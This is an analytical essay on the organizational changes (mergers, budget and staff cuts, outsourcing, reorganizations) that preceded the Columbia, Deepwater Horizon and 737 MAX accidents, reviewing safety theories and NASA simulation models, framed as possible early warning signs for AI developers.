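# Organizational changes years before the 737 MAX, Columbia and Deepwater Horizon accidents, and their value as early indicators for AI developers

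## The three accidents and the organizational changes that came before them

Investigators usually start by establishing the physical cause of a major accident, such as a broken part or a failed seal. Official inquiries often also examine how the organization in charge let it happen, and they sometimes trace the accident to a merger, budget cuts or a reorganization years earlier. The losses of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon in 2010 and two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019 are among the best-known cases. NASA, BP and Boeing had each gone through large organizational changes that critics later blamed for weakening safety. If the critics are right, similar changes might serve as early warnings elsewhere, including at AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Whether they can depends on what happened in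 the older cases and in what order.

### What happened

About 82 seconds after Columbia launched on 16 January 2003, a large piece of insulating foam came off the external fuel tank and struck the front edge of the left wing, breaching its heat-resistant panels. Engineers first noticed the strike the next day, when they reviewed the launch film. Some of them wanted pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers turned them down. On 1 February, as the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere, superheated air entered through the breach and melted the wing's aluminum structure from the inside. Columbia broke up over Texas 16 minutes before its scheduled landing, killing all seven astronauts aboard. The fullest account is the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003).

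The Deepwater Horizon rig belonged to the drilling contractor Transocean, which was working for BP at the Macondo well, about 50 miles off Louisiana. On 20 April 2010 the crew was plugging the well so that BP could come back for the oil later. Cement at the bottom had failed to seal off the oil and gas. BP and Transocean staff should have recognized this from a pressure test, but they misread it. They then removed the heavy drilling mud that was holding the oil and gas down. Oil and gas flowed into the well for almost an hour without anyone noticing. By the time the crew closed the blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the sea floor, some oil and gas had already got past it, and the rig exploded. Eleven people died, 17 were seriously injured and the rig sank. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) puts the spill at a reported 4 million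 barrels.

The 737 MAX is a version of Boeing's 737 with larger engines, which made it less stable in some critical situations. Boeing therefore added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushes the nose down in certain conditions. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and when that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly. Most pilots did not know it existed. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. Federal guidelines assume that a pilot will respond to unwanted MCAS activation within four seconds. One of Boeing's test pilots had needed more than ten seconds in a simulator, according to a congressional press release, *After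 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020).

The official inquiries into all three accidents found faults in management as well as hardware. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA's management practices were as much a cause of the accident as the foam. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill's *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011) traced every technical failure at Macondo to management. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, blamed Boeing's management and the Federal Aviation Administration, the regulator that had certified the aircraft.

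A finding that management was at fault does not show that an earlier merger was. The commission's lawyers limited their management findings to the Macondo well. The House report covers the 1997 merger in about two of its 238 pages, relying on press accounts, an economist's research and what current and former employees told the committee. Only the Columbia board made the organization's history a main subject of its inquiry.

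### The changes and their lead times

A structural change is a merger, reorganization, relocation, outsourcing, large budget or staff cut, or change of top leadership. Single technical, product or operating decisions do not count, so the definition excludes Boeing's 2011 decision to put new engines on the 737 instead of designing a new airplane, even though the crashes are hard to imagine without it. The lead time is the interval between a structural change and the accident that people later linked to it.

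| Accident | Structural change | Date | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | Boeing merges with McDonnell Douglas, whose chief executive becomes Boeing's president | August 1997 | 21 years |
| 737 MAX | Boeing moves its headquarters from Seattle to Chicago | 2001 | 17 years |
| Columbia | NASA announces a goal of saving 3 to 5 percent a year on the Shuttle | early 1991 | 12 years |
| Deepwater Horizon | BP merges with Amoco | December 1998 | 11 years |
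| Columbia | Daniel Goldin takes over as head of NASA | April 1992 | nearly 11 years |
| Deepwater Horizon | BP buys ARCO | April 2000 | 10 years |
| Columbia | NASA moves Shuttle management from headquarters to Johnson Space Center in Houston | February 1996 | 7 years |
| Columbia | NASA signs a contract giving most Shuttle operations to a private company, United Space Alliance | October 1996 | just over 6 years |
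| Deepwater Horizon | Tony Hayward replaces John Browne as BP's chief executive | May 2007 | 3 years |
| Columbia | Goldin leaves NASA | November 2001 | 14 months |
| Columbia | Boeing, as a NASA contractor, finishes moving debris-damage analysis from California to Houston | January 2003 | a month or less |
| Deepwater Horizon | BP separates engineering from operations in the unit drilling Macondo | early April 2010 | under 3 weeks |

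The NASA dates come from the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the Boeing dates from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, and the date of the April 2010 reorganization from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill. The dates of BP's mergers and its change of chief executive are on the corporate record. For the 737 MAX, years are counted to the first crash.

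These figures are less exact than they look, because gradual changes have no single date to measure from. The Shuttle workforce, including contractors, fell from 30,091 in 1993 to 17,462 in 2002. The lead time is 12 years if measured from the first savings goal, but about five if measured from the end of the last big round of cuts, in 1997. BP decentralized by transferring authority, budgets and safety responsibility to separate business units, but this took so long that it has no row in the table. Boeing's 21 years include the 14 between the merger and the company's 2011 decision to build the 737 MAX, so any effect the merger had on the aircraft came through much later decisions.

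Most of the changes with long lead times affected a whole company or agency. The two with the shortest lead times were small reorganizations of engineering work, close to the people who would soon face the problem. For those two, investigators had emails, named engineers and dated plans as evidence.

### Indicators, safety culture and two meanings of "safe"

A lagging indicator, such as an injury rate, measures harm that has already happened. A leading indicator can be observed before the harm and changes the estimate of how likely it is. Some events are both. Drillers call it a kick when oil or gas forces its way into a well, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board reports that Transocean recorded 71 kicks in 2009. Each was a small failure that had already happened, but a rise in their number would also have been a reason to worry more about a blowout. The Chemical Safety Board separates real-time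 indicators, which can guide decisions the same day, from slow-moving ones, which describe the management system and take longer to show a trend. A structural change such as a merger would be a slow-moving indicator. It is also a cruder sign than a count of kicks, because it provides no measure that rises with the danger.

An indicator's value depends on the kind of harm it tracks as much as on its timing. Personal safety is the prevention of individual injuries such as slips and falls, while process safety is the prevention of rare, catastrophic failures of a technical system. Deepwater Horizon had a good personal safety record. It had won several safety awards, and the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill notes that managers from BP and Transocean were visiting on the day of the blowout partly to recognize the rig's performance. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found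 that both companies measured and rewarded low injury rates but did not give process safety the same attention. Similarly, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought NASA's safety practices on the shop floor were effective but its oversight of the Shuttle as a system was flawed. So a company can see its injury rate hold steady or fall after a merger or staff cut and still learn almost nothing about its chance of a disaster.

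Structural changes are said to damage safety culture, meaning the shared values and habits that determine how an organization treats risk in practice. The definition refers to practice because surveys can mislead. An assessment of Transocean a month before the blowout found that workers saw the culture as relatively strong in some respects, though it also found weaknesses in safety leadership. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board defines safety culture more narrowly, as the characteristics and attitudes that make safety the top priority. That definition is less useful for comparing organizations because, read strictly, it doesn't allow for a bad safety culture.

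The board also wrote that an organization's culture "persists through reorganizations and the departure of key personnel," which is hard to reconcile with treating structural change as a warning. But Harry Stonecipher, who came to Boeing from McDonnell Douglas and became its president, agreed in a 2004 interview that he had changed Boeing's culture and said that this had been the intent, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, which quotes the interview. The two views are compatible if culture changes after a merger but takes a decade or so. That would fit the longer lead times in the table, but it would also make the claim very hard to test, because many other things change over ten or twenty years.

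### Four questions for the evidence

After a disaster, earlier signs seem clearer than they were at the time, so we have to ask the same four questions about each piece of evidence on these changes.

The table shows that the organizational changes came before the accidents, but not that they came before the weaknesses behind them. BP reorganized the Macondo team in early April 2010, and the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill describes confusion afterwards about who had authority over what. But in March the team's engineering leader had already written to his counterpart in operations that they could not fight about every decision. The reorganization may have made that friction worse, but it did not start it. NASA also had schedule pressure and a silent safety program before it lost the shuttle Challenger in 1986, five years before the first savings goal in the table.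 The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that both problems had returned by 2003. Budget cuts may have helped to bring them back.

Boeing's move of debris-damage analysis to Houston comes closest to having a traceable path to an accident. Engineers in Huntington Beach, California, had always run or overseen Crater, a program that estimates how deeply debris will penetrate the Shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. Columbia's last flight was the first without their direct involvement. The engineer who ran Crater had used it only twice before and had reservations about using it on this piece of foam, which was some 400 times larger than anything in the tests behind the program, but did not consult the California team. These steps are all on record, but they don't establish that the move led to the accident. Crater predicted damage deeper than the tile was thick, and the engineers assessing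 the strike discounted the result because the program normally overestimated. More experienced analysts might have insisted that nobody knew how it behaved at that size, but it is unknown whether managers who had refused to ask for photographs would have listened.

Some changes that followed mergers have not been shown to have contributed to the accidents. Transocean's merger with another driller, GlobalSantaFe, led it to adopt a new maintenance system, which it installed on Deepwater Horizon in September 2009, seven months before the explosion. The crew found the system confusing and full of duplicate or irrelevant orders, but the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill found no reason to believe that maintenance problems had contributed to the explosion, except possibly those with the blowout preventer.

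Plenty of organizations merge, move or cut staff and never have a disaster, and the more common such changes are, the less they help identify which organizations will have one. An accident may also have been likely without the changes. In 1989, before the cuts began, the U.S. Office of Technology Assessment, an agency that advised Congress, estimated the Shuttle's reliability at between 97 and 99 percent per flight. Challenger was lost on the program's 25th flight and Columbia on its 113th, 88 flights later. At a constant 98 percent, the chance of losing at least one shuttle in 88 flights is 1 − 0.98⁸⁸, or about 83 percent, and at 99 percent it is about 59 percent. On those estimates, a second loss was more likely than not even if NASA had left its budget and structure alone. The cuts may have raised the odds further, but one accident isn't enough to tell by how much.

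The three cases differed in how much anyone could have done at the time. Someone worried by the Boeing merger in 1997 could have argued for protecting the engineers' influence in general, but could not have asked for a second sensor for software that did not yet exist. At Macondo the problem was specific, but there was little time to act on it. On 17 April 2010 the manager in charge of well operations asked his superior, "What is my authority?" The superior answered that he did not think anything had changed, and the well blew out three days later. The best chance to act came when Boeing's Shuttle work moved to Houston. In October 2002 the Shuttle program predicted in a risk assessment that the move would increase the risk to missions through the end of 2003, because few of the experienced engineers were willing to relocate. NASA and United Space Alliance drew up a transition plan to address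 this. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, when Columbia launched they had not fully carried out the plan, and the replacements' training was uneven.

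## How a reorganization could weaken safety years later: theories and simulation

Safety researchers have four well-known theories of how a merger could help cause an accident 20 years later without alarming the people who work there in the meantime. Most of the theories deal with industrial accidents in general, so it helps to apply each one to the same invented case, in which a chemical company buys a rival. To pay for the deal, the board cuts the central engineering staff by a quarter and puts the remaining inspectors under the managers of individual plants. Eight years later, a pressure-relief valve that nobody has tested for two years fails to open, and a tank explodes.

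### Four accounts of the delay

In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (1976), the British sociologist Barry Turner compared the public inquiries into three disasters. One was at Aberfan in Wales, where a tip of coal waste slid onto a school in 1966, three years after the local council had written to the coal board about the danger. Turner called the time before a disaster its incubation period, when events that contradict people's beliefs about the hazards build up without anyone noticing or understanding them. In the inquiries he found rigid institutional beliefs, neglected complaints from outsiders, and "decoys", problems that drew attention away from the worse one. UNESP's *A incubação dos desastres*, a set of Brazilian teaching slides, gives the definition of a disaster from the 1997 edition of Turner's book. It includes the collapse of precautions that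 people had until then accepted as adequate, so surprise is part of the definition.

In the chemical company, the engineers who know why the valve needs testing leave after the merger, and their successors treat the test as paperwork. An operator reports that the valve sticks, but addresses the report to a department that no longer exists. The decoy is the work of combining two computer systems, which keeps managers busy. Someone watching during those eight years would see unanswered complaints and small oddities that don't fit the official view of the plant, and an outsider might well see them first.

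The psychologist James Reason focused on the safeguards. In *Human Error* (1990) and *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), he distinguished active failures by operators, which have almost immediate effects, from latent conditions created by managers and designers, which can exist for years before contributing to an accident. Reason pictured a system's defenses as slices of Swiss cheese, with an accident happening when the holes line up. In the invented case, the staff cut opens one hole because nobody tests the valve, and moving the inspectors opens another because nobody independent checks the test records.

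This account can explain a long lead time even if nothing gets steadily worse. Suppose that dangerous pressure builds up in the tank 50 times a year and that three independent defenses each fail one time in a hundred. All three fail together one time in a million, or about once in 20,000 years. If the reorganization raises each failure rate to one in ten, the combined rate rises a thousandfold and the plant can expect an explosion about every 20 years. It would still have a 61 percent chance (0.999⁵⁰⁰) of getting through the first ten years without one, even though someone testing the valves could find the problem in weeks.

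In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen (1997) described a process in which safety steadily worsens. People have a lot of freedom in how they do their jobs, and Rasmussen drew that freedom as a space with three edges: economic failure, an unacceptable workload, and the limit of safe performance. Managers demand efficiency to avoid economic failure, and workers look for easier ways to do things to keep their workload acceptable. Individual changes in practice are irregular, but together these two pressures make the average drift toward the safety limit. Backup defenses hide the drift, because breaching one "has no immediate, visible effect."

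On this account, the chemical company tests the valve less and less often without anyone deciding to stop. Each test takes the tank out of service for a day. The debt from the merger makes that day harder to afford, and the staff cut leaves fewer people to do the work. A manager postpones one test by a month and nothing goes wrong, so a one-month delay becomes normal, and later a two-month delay does too.

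Rasmussen's main example was the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987 after leaving port with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. He traced the accident to decisions by people in ship design, harbor design, cargo, passenger management, scheduling and operations. Each was trying to be cost-effective in their own area, and none could see the whole system. One of their decisions was to transfer the ship to the Zeebrugge route, which changed the docking procedure. Rasmussen thought that if someone had prevented the final mistake in a case like this, another mistake would very likely have set off the accident at some other time.

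Rasmussen pointed out that workers practically never follow instructions to the letter, which is why civil servants can strike by doing so. An observer would therefore see plenty of broken rules during the drift but learn little from them. Asking whether anyone knows how close the operation is to its safety limit would be more useful. Rasmussen mentioned changes of ownership only in passing, when he repeated a marine official's worry that banks and investors were taking over the running of ships from shipping professionals.

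The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins is the only one of the four who directly blames organizational structure. In *Organising for Safety* (2019), he argues that decentralized structures allow profit and production to take precedence over safety, with BP as one of his main examples. SafetyAtWorkBlog's *Hopkins challenges safety culture advocates to look at structure* (2019) quotes his central claim that an organization's culture is "determined to a large extent by its organisational structure," and calls the book a radical departure from his earlier ones.

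Hopkins's argument implies that the chemical company's inspectors would behave differently under their new boss. An inspector's pay and promotion now depend on a plant manager whose own bonus depends on output, so the inspector learns which objections are welcome and stops insisting on the valve test. His private values may not have changed. Hopkins would still call this a change of culture, because he uses the word to mean "the ways we do things around here," according to Safe Work Australia, which published a talk of his on the subject.

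Of the four accounts, this one gives the earliest warning, because the new reporting lines are visible on the day the company announces them. It also implies that "merger" is too broad a category, since Hopkins would have no particular reason to worry about a merger that left the inspectors under a strong central office. He could worry a great deal about a reorganization that took them out of that office's control, even if no merger took place.

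### A simulation of NASA's safety organization

In *Modeling, Analyzing, and Engineering NASA's Safety Culture*, Leveson, Barrett and colleagues (2005) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tried to turn this kind of story into equations. They used system dynamics, a method that tracks quantities, such as the number of safety engineers, and the rates at which they change. Their introductory example is news spreading through 100 people. If K people know it, it reaches K(100 − K)/100 more people a month. That is about one a month at the start, when one person knows, and 25 a month when half do. Solving the equation gives 17 people after three months and 80 after six. The news spreads slowly at first and then much faster, even though the rule stays the same and no outside event triggers the change.

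Their simplest model of the Columbia accident has three feedback loops. In the first, successful launches raise expectations, which increase the pressure to launch, which leads to more launches. In the second, safety work prevents accidents, so people conclude that the problems are fixed and put less effort into safety. In the third, declining safety leads to accidents, which end the run of success and eventually stop the other two loops. Budget cuts imposed from outside weaken the safety effort further. Because accidents usually take years to follow, managers conclude that the cuts did no harm and make more, so the delay in this model both hides the danger and adds to it.

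The full model has nine connected parts: the launch rate, the safety budget, the status of the safety staff, their numbers and skills, the effectiveness of their work, learning from incidents, the aging of the Shuttle, how successful top managers think the program is, and technical risk. The effects of a budget decision can pass through most of these parts before they reach the hardware. Less money and lower priority reduce the status of safety work, so good engineers go elsewhere. Investigations get worse, and NASA fixes symptoms instead of causes. Risk rises while launches continue and top managers think the program is successful.

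When Leveson and colleagues ran the model, each accident made safety a higher priority than performance, but only until roughly the time the Shuttle flew again. Risk dipped slightly and then resumed climbing. They also simulated four levels of outsourcing. More contracting barely changed risk until NASA could no longer oversee its contractors, after which risk rose steeply. An agency that looked for early signs of harm after each round of outsourcing would therefore find almost none until it had lost that oversight.

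In *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems*, Dulac, Leveson and colleagues (2005) then added the Independent Technical Authority to their model. NASA created this body after Columbia to give safety decisions to senior engineers who did not answer to project managers. They ran the model 200 times, varying the settings for the new authority by up to 30 percent in either direction. In more than three-quarters of the runs, the authority kept risk low for a long time. In the rest, it gained credibility and then lost it, and risk rose quickly. So the same reorganization could keep risk low or let it rise, given somewhat different staffing and support.

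The runs also suggested that the number of problems under investigation gives earlier warning than the number of waivers, which let a mission go ahead without meeting a requirement. Waivers accumulated only once risk was already rising fast. The group thought one of the most promising signs was the authority's ability to keep recruiting the best engineers, because employees know which jobs their organization takes seriously.

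Two years later, *Demonstration of a New Dynamic Approach to Risk Analysis* (Dulac, Owens and colleagues, 2007) presented a similar model for the spacecraft that NASA planned to develop next, based partly on interviews with 44 employees. The interviews suggested that an experienced recruit needed about three months to become fully productive, and an entry-level one up to two years. A staff cut can therefore keep harming an agency's work for some time after it starts hiring again. In the simulated runs, aggressively enforcing schedules changed the completion date by less than two percent but made the finished system much less safe.

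These curves do not reconstruct NASA's history. The Shuttle runs cover 1,000 months, or 83 years, while the real Shuttle flew for 30. Leveson and colleagues checked each part of the model through expert review and by seeing whether its output looked reasonable, which is a much weaker test than matching the actual sequence of budgets, launches and accidents. They also built the model partly from the official reports on Challenger and Columbia, so its resemblance to those reports does not independently support the model or the reports. The new authority helped in the simulation because they assumed, and said openly, that it would have respected staff, more power, and people willing to report problems to it. The modelers also put in the accident near the end of the successful runs, as Dulac and colleagues explain.

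The group had also meant to analyze NASA's reporting lines, but decided that the existing structure was "too much of a mess" to make a useful model and concentrated on behavior instead. The model therefore left out much of what Hopkins would have wanted to examine.

Models can fit data better when they cover a smaller part of an organization. Dulac and colleagues used NASA employment data to calibrate the technical workforce part of their 2007 model, though they advised readers to compare runs with one another and not to rely on the numbers. In *Using Phase Space Attractors to Evaluate System Safety Constraint Enforcement*, Owens (2009) modeled how Mission Control rewrites procedures during a flight. He calibrated the model with data from five Shuttle missions, and its remaining errors were small. But Mission Control rewrites procedures all the time, which provides far more data for calibration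 than NASA's two shuttle losses.

### Whether culture outlasts reorganizations

All of this assumes that reorganizing an institution changes how it behaves. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board remarked that culture persists through reorganizations, which suggests otherwise. The board had some evidence, because the silent safety program of the Challenger years, which lacked independence and authority, was back by 2003. Leveson and colleagues drew a similar lesson from NASA's experience, that changing structures alone might lower risk for a while, but people would probably undo the changes unless shared values changed too.

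Hopkins thinks this gets the order wrong. In a paper quoted in *Safety culture or safety behavior?*, a blog post about his work, he calls changing the way people think "nigh impossible" and recommends structures that monitor whether they follow procedures. *Culture follows structure*, from the English health-care investigator HSSIB, likewise attributes staff's silence about a danger to the system they work in rather than to their character. Someone who agrees with Hopkins could also point out that independence and authority are features of structure. If NASA's safety staff still lacked both in 2003, the reforms after Challenger had not made the structural changes that mattered most, and the case is a poor test of what those changes would do.

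The two sides may be describing different kinds of change. A board can break up an experienced engineering group much faster than it can build one, so reorganizations could damage safety easily but repair it only with difficulty. If so, NASA's failure to reform would not be evidence that a company can decentralize safely.

### Whether any evidence could count against drift

A more basic objection, which applies most strongly to Turner and Rasmussen, is that investigators can nearly always find cost pressure, skipped steps and an ignored warning after an accident, because companies that never have an accident have these too. A plant that explodes can be described as having drifted to the limit, and one that doesn't can be described as still drifting, so no outcome could count against a theory used in this way. The start of Turner's incubation period is similarly open, because his definition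 gives no rule for whether to trace it back to the merger, to the recession that led to the merger, or to the founding of the company.

*Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* reports a model that reproduces the drift Rasmussen described. The simulation shows that his account is coherent, but not that any real organization drifted this way.

Rasmussen's own proposals would make drift testable. He wanted researchers to work out where the limit of safe operation lies for a particular hazard and to make it visible to the people working near it. If the chemical company needs to test its valve every six months, the theory predicts that the intervals will lengthen under cost pressure, and ten years of cuts with no change in the intervals would be evidence against it. But Rasmussen also held that the control of hazards "cannot be studied at a general level across systems," so a single warning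 sign is unlikely to work for both airliners and oil wells. His claim that some other mistake would have triggered the accident anyway still can't be tested, because nobody can rerun the history.

Reason also conceded that latent conditions are inevitable in any organization. He later worried that investigators were looking too far from the accident, because remote factors don't distinguish organizations that have accidents from those that don't. If he was right, these factors have a likelihood ratio close to one, meaning they appear about as often without a disaster as before one. A merger ten years earlier would then be nearly worthless as a warning by itself, even if it contributed to the accident.

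Hopkins's claim is the easiest to test, because anyone can classify companies by who controls their safety staff and compare their safety records. But much of his own evidence comes from studies of companies that had already had an accident.

The MIT group named warning signs in advance. If the number of unresolved problems grew and good engineers stopped applying for safety jobs, risk should be rising, even if nothing had gone wrong yet. Dulac and colleagues acknowledged that the number of unresolved problems could mislead, since the safety authority might not be hearing about them, and that no single measure was likely to be enough. They left testing the signs at the real NASA to later work.

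## NASA before Columbia: budget cuts, staff cuts and outsourcing, 1991–2003

The MIT simulations started from budget decisions like those NASA made in the 1990s. The main record of NASA's decisions is *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), the second part of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report. Board members and staff reviewed more than 50 earlier reports on NASA. One member, the former astronaut Sally Ride, had also served on the Challenger inquiry.

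### What NASA had set up after Challenger

That earlier inquiry, the Rogers Commission, blamed the 1986 accident partly on poor communication between managers and partly on a safety staff without independence. NASA responded by moving control of the Shuttle from Johnson Space Center in Houston to headquarters in Washington, away from the rivalries between its field centers. It also created a headquarters safety office. The commission had wanted this office to have direct authority over safety work throughout the agency, but NASA left the safety staff at each center under that center's director. These staff got most of their funding from the programs they were supposed to check. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that NASA "did not have an independent and effective safety organization."

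The cuts therefore affected a safety system that was already weak. By early 1991, less than three years after the Shuttle returned to flight, some people thought NASA had overreacted to Challenger and added too many layers of inspection. The first savings goal was a response to that view.

### Less money and fewer people

In 1990 a White House committee led by the aerospace executive Norman Augustine warned that NASA was trying to do too much with its money and would probably lose another Shuttle within several years. The committee recommended increasing NASA's budget by about 10 percent a year after inflation. Instead, NASA's purchasing power fell by 13 percent between 1993 and 2002, and the Shuttle program's fell by about 40 percent.

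The Shuttle's budget did worse than the rest of NASA's largely because of the International Space Station. In 1994 the White House budget office insisted that any cost overruns on the station come out of the human space flight budget, where the Shuttle was the only other large program. In fiscal year 1997 alone, NASA moved $190 million from the Shuttle to the station. Closing a field center might have saved money, but the centers, their contractors and their members of Congress resisted. That left the Shuttle's large workforce as the obvious place to cut.

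| | 1993 | 1997 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle budget, not adjusted for inflation | $4.05 billion | $2.96 billion | $3.27 billion |
| Total Shuttle workforce | 30,091 | 19,476 | 17,462 |
| NASA employees on the Shuttle | 3,781 | 2,195 | 1,718 |
| of whom at headquarters | 120 | 20 | 12 |
| Contractor employees on the Shuttle | 26,310 | 17,281 | 15,744 |
| Shuttle flights | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| Workers per flight | about 4,300 | about 2,400 | about 4,400 |

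The figures come from the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, except for the last row, which divides the workforce by the number of flights in the fiscal year. The Shuttle had as many workers per flight in 2002 as in 1993 because it flew less often, but staffing may still have been inadequate, since the program needed many of these workers however often it flew. The ratio also suggests that the strain was greatest around 1997, when eight flights followed the deepest cuts, but no accident happened then.

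NASA's own Shuttle staff shrank by 55 percent and the contractors' by 40 percent, so each remaining NASA employee had more contractor work to oversee. Across the agency, NASA cut staff through retirements, ordinary departures and buyouts, and it froze hiring for most of the decade. These methods avoid layoffs but give managers little control over which skills they lose. By early 2000, studies had convinced NASA's leaders that the cuts had left serious gaps in skills and an overworked core staff. The director of Kennedy Space Center, Roy Bridges, had threatened to resign unless NASA reversed the cuts to his staff, especially those working on safety.

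According to a report by the engineers' union IFPTE (2003), which had an interest in protecting NASA jobs, 14,268 civil servants left NASA during the downsizing and 8,173 joined. Scientists and engineers over 60 outnumbered those under 30 by three to one.

NASA also postponed improvements to the Shuttle. Annual spending on upgrades fell from $454.5 million in 1994 to $175.2 million in 1999, partly because NASA kept expecting to replace the Shuttle soon, which made heavy spending on it hard to justify.

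### "Faster, better, cheaper"

Daniel Goldin, who ran NASA from 1992 to 2001, wanted to change how the agency was managed as well as save money. Following the management thinker W. Edwards Deming, he tried to have headquarters set direction and leave operations to the units below it, and to make the people doing the work responsible for its quality. On this view, extra checks and balances were unnecessary and sometimes harmful. Goldin also wanted to free NASA's engineers from routine Shuttle work so that they could finish the space station and prepare to send people to Mars. In 1994 he called warnings about budget cuts harming Shuttle safety "a bunch of crap." In 1999 he told the White House that the country faced a "Space Launch Crisis" and that the budget for upgrades was too small to improve safety significantly.

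His slogan, "faster, better, cheaper," applied mainly to robotic missions. The space historian Howard McCurdy counts 16 of these in the 1990s, of which six failed, four of them in 1999. NASA lost the $125 million Mars Climate Orbiter because its builder, Lockheed Martin, calculated trajectories in English units while NASA navigated in metric ones. The $165 million Mars Polar Lander crashed three months later, and IFPTE reports that NASA's investigators found nobody had tested the whole system before launch. Two small probes travelling with the lander also disappeared.

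Ten successes in 16 missions is not obviously a bad record for robotic spacecraft. All 16 together cost less than one traditional planetary mission, so NASA could accept losing some of them. That reasoning cannot apply to a vehicle with seven people aboard, and no one at NASA proposed accepting more Shuttle losses to save money. But the Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought that the slogan, combined with cuts to safety staff, signaled to Shuttle workers that their leaders valued efficiency much more strongly than it signaled that they valued safety. This is plausible, but the board inferred it from the circumstances and did not measure how workers understood the message.

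### The Kraft report

In March 1995 a committee led by Christopher Kraft, NASA's first flight director, described the Shuttle as "a mature and reliable system." It recommended that NASA give most operations to one company, reduce its oversight, freeze the Shuttle's design, and shrink the safety organization "without reducing safety."

The word "mature" mattered because it affected how engineers would respond to unexpected events. An unexpected event on an experimental vehicle is a reason to stop and find out why it happened, but engineers who consider the vehicle mature can treat the event as a repair job if the vehicle returns safely. The Rogers Commission had already criticized NASA for forgetting that the Shuttle was still experimental, and the Columbia board thought Kraft's description was wrong.

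NASA acted on most of the advice. A staff review finished in early 1995 concluded that the program could cut another 5,900 workers without compromising safety, and NASA made those cuts in fiscal years 1996 and 1997. It also halted several planned upgrades but reversed that decision a year later.

### The move to Houston

In February 1996 Goldin returned management of the Shuttle from headquarters to Johnson Space Center, undoing one of the main reforms made after the Challenger accident. Bryan O'Connor, who ran the program at headquarters, argued that NASA was going back to a flawed structure. "It is a safety issue," he said, and pointed out that the headquarters arrangement had worked for ten years without a mishap. Goldin listened to his objections several times but went ahead, and O'Connor resigned.

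The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the 1996 move revived some of the old rivalries and communication problems between centers. It also criticized safety oversight in Houston, where one official represented the center, the Shuttle program and headquarters on safety. Before each launch, he had to give an independent assessment of work he was responsible for. The board called this a failure of checks and balances. However, the move did not create the underlying problem, since safety staff had depended on the programs for money all along.

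### The operations contract

United Space Alliance took over most Shuttle operations under the Space Flight Operations Contract of October 1996. Lockheed Martin and Rockwell owned the company jointly until Boeing bought Rockwell's share that December. Before the contract, NASA had managed 86 Shuttle contracts with 56 firms, so there was a reasonable case for simplifying.

To protect safety, NASA's contract required United Space Alliance to meet a series of safety requirements before it could earn any performance fee. But the company also kept 35 percent of any savings it made, which gave it a reason to do less work. By one estimate, the contract saved NASA more than $1 billion in its first six years, although supporters had predicted $500 million to $1 billion every year.

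Direct inspection was the safeguard most affected. NASA employees had checked the contractor's work at set points, a system NASA called oversight. Under the new system, called insight, they relied more on audits and contractor data. NASA cut the number of mandatory inspection points by more than half. Experienced engineers changed jobs, less experienced people took over the monitoring, and NASA came to depend on the contractor to find problems as well as fix them.

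In 2001 the Shuttle program also stopped requiring Boeing, which analyzed hazards for United Space Alliance, to consider the vehicle as a whole. Boeing then examined only individual subsystems. Such an analysis can miss a hazard like foam coming off the fuel tank and hitting the wing, because it involves two parts of the Shuttle that different offices managed.

Even so, the board found no evidence that consolidating the contracts had by itself added technical risk. It did blame the transfer of responsibilities for complicating the program and creating barriers to communication. The contract for the external tank, the source of the foam, never moved to United Space Alliance because Marshall Space Flight Center and its contractors resisted the transfer. Outsourcing therefore can't easily explain why the foam came off, though it may have affected how NASA judged the foam strike.

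### The warnings

Critics objected as soon as the plans became public. In May 1995 the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, an independent group that Congress created after a 1967 fire killed three astronauts, wrote that calling the Shuttle mature "smacks of a complacency which may lead to serious mishaps." The space policy analyst John Pike predicted that people would one day see the Kraft report as the turning point that led to the next Shuttle accident.

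In August 1995 José Garcia, a senior engineer at Kennedy Space Center, wrote to President Clinton that NASA's plans were "the biggest threat to the safety of the crew since the Challenger disaster." His letter is more useful than most of the warnings because he named a specific safeguard. At Kennedy, a NASA team and a contractor team of engineers checked each other's work, and Garcia thought this expensive duplication was the main reason the Shuttle had a better record than other launch vehicles. IFPTE quotes him as saying it would be better to cancel human space flight than to endanger a crew in this way.

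In November 1996 the safety panel reviewed the new contract and concluded that streamlining had not created unacceptable risks. The next serious alarm came in July 1999, when Columbia had a short circuit and cooling tubes ruptured during a flight. Goldin set up the Shuttle Independent Assessment Team under Harry McDonald, the director of NASA's Ames Research Center, and it reported in March 2000.

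McDonald's team found that cost-cutting was weakening NASA's risk management, and that in some important technical areas only one person had the necessary knowledge. It warned about "success-engendered safety optimism," the tendency to accept a risk because earlier flights had survived it. It wanted safety staff to provide independent oversight again, not just audits. It also thought that problems noticed on the shop floor weren't reliably reaching managers. These findings closely resemble what happened during Columbia's last flight in January 2003.

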